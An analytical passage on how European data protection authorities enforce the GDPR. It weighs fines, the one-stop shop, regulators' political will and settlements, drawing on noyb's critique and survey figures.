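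Yet Ireland has imposed more in fines than any other country, partly because of pressure from other authorities. In 2021, for example, the DPC proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, then raised the fine to €225 million after the EDPB intervened. The one-stop shop can therefore correct a lenient draft, but it has been much less effective when a lead authority takes years to write one. The 2027 deadlines address these delays, which makes them more promising than noyb acknowledges.

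Political will is the hardest explanation to test. noyb reports growing pressure on regulators to interpret the GDPR in favour of business, but issuing few fines doesn't prove that a regulator gave in. The Dutch authority has the lowest share of cases ending in a fine, yet it fined the country's tax administration twice over the childcare benefits scandal.

Regulators can fairly argue that they achieve more than their fines show. Google changed how it handled users' data before its fine in September 2026, and the DPC obtained promises about AI agents without fining anyone. Thirty-two authorities questioned 764 organisations in 2025 about how they handle erasure requests, and then published recommendations. A settlement that gives someone her data within weeks may be better for her than a fine on the company six years later.

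This reply is weakened because companies sometimes disobey orders, as Foodinho's second case and Clearview's refusals show. In a 2024 survey by noyb, 67.4 percent of data protection professionals said that a decision with a fine against their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 61.5 percent said the same of fines against other organisations. These are opinions rather than observed behaviour, but the respondents work with those managers. Authorities could help settle the argument by publishing whether companies obeyed each order and how long they took.
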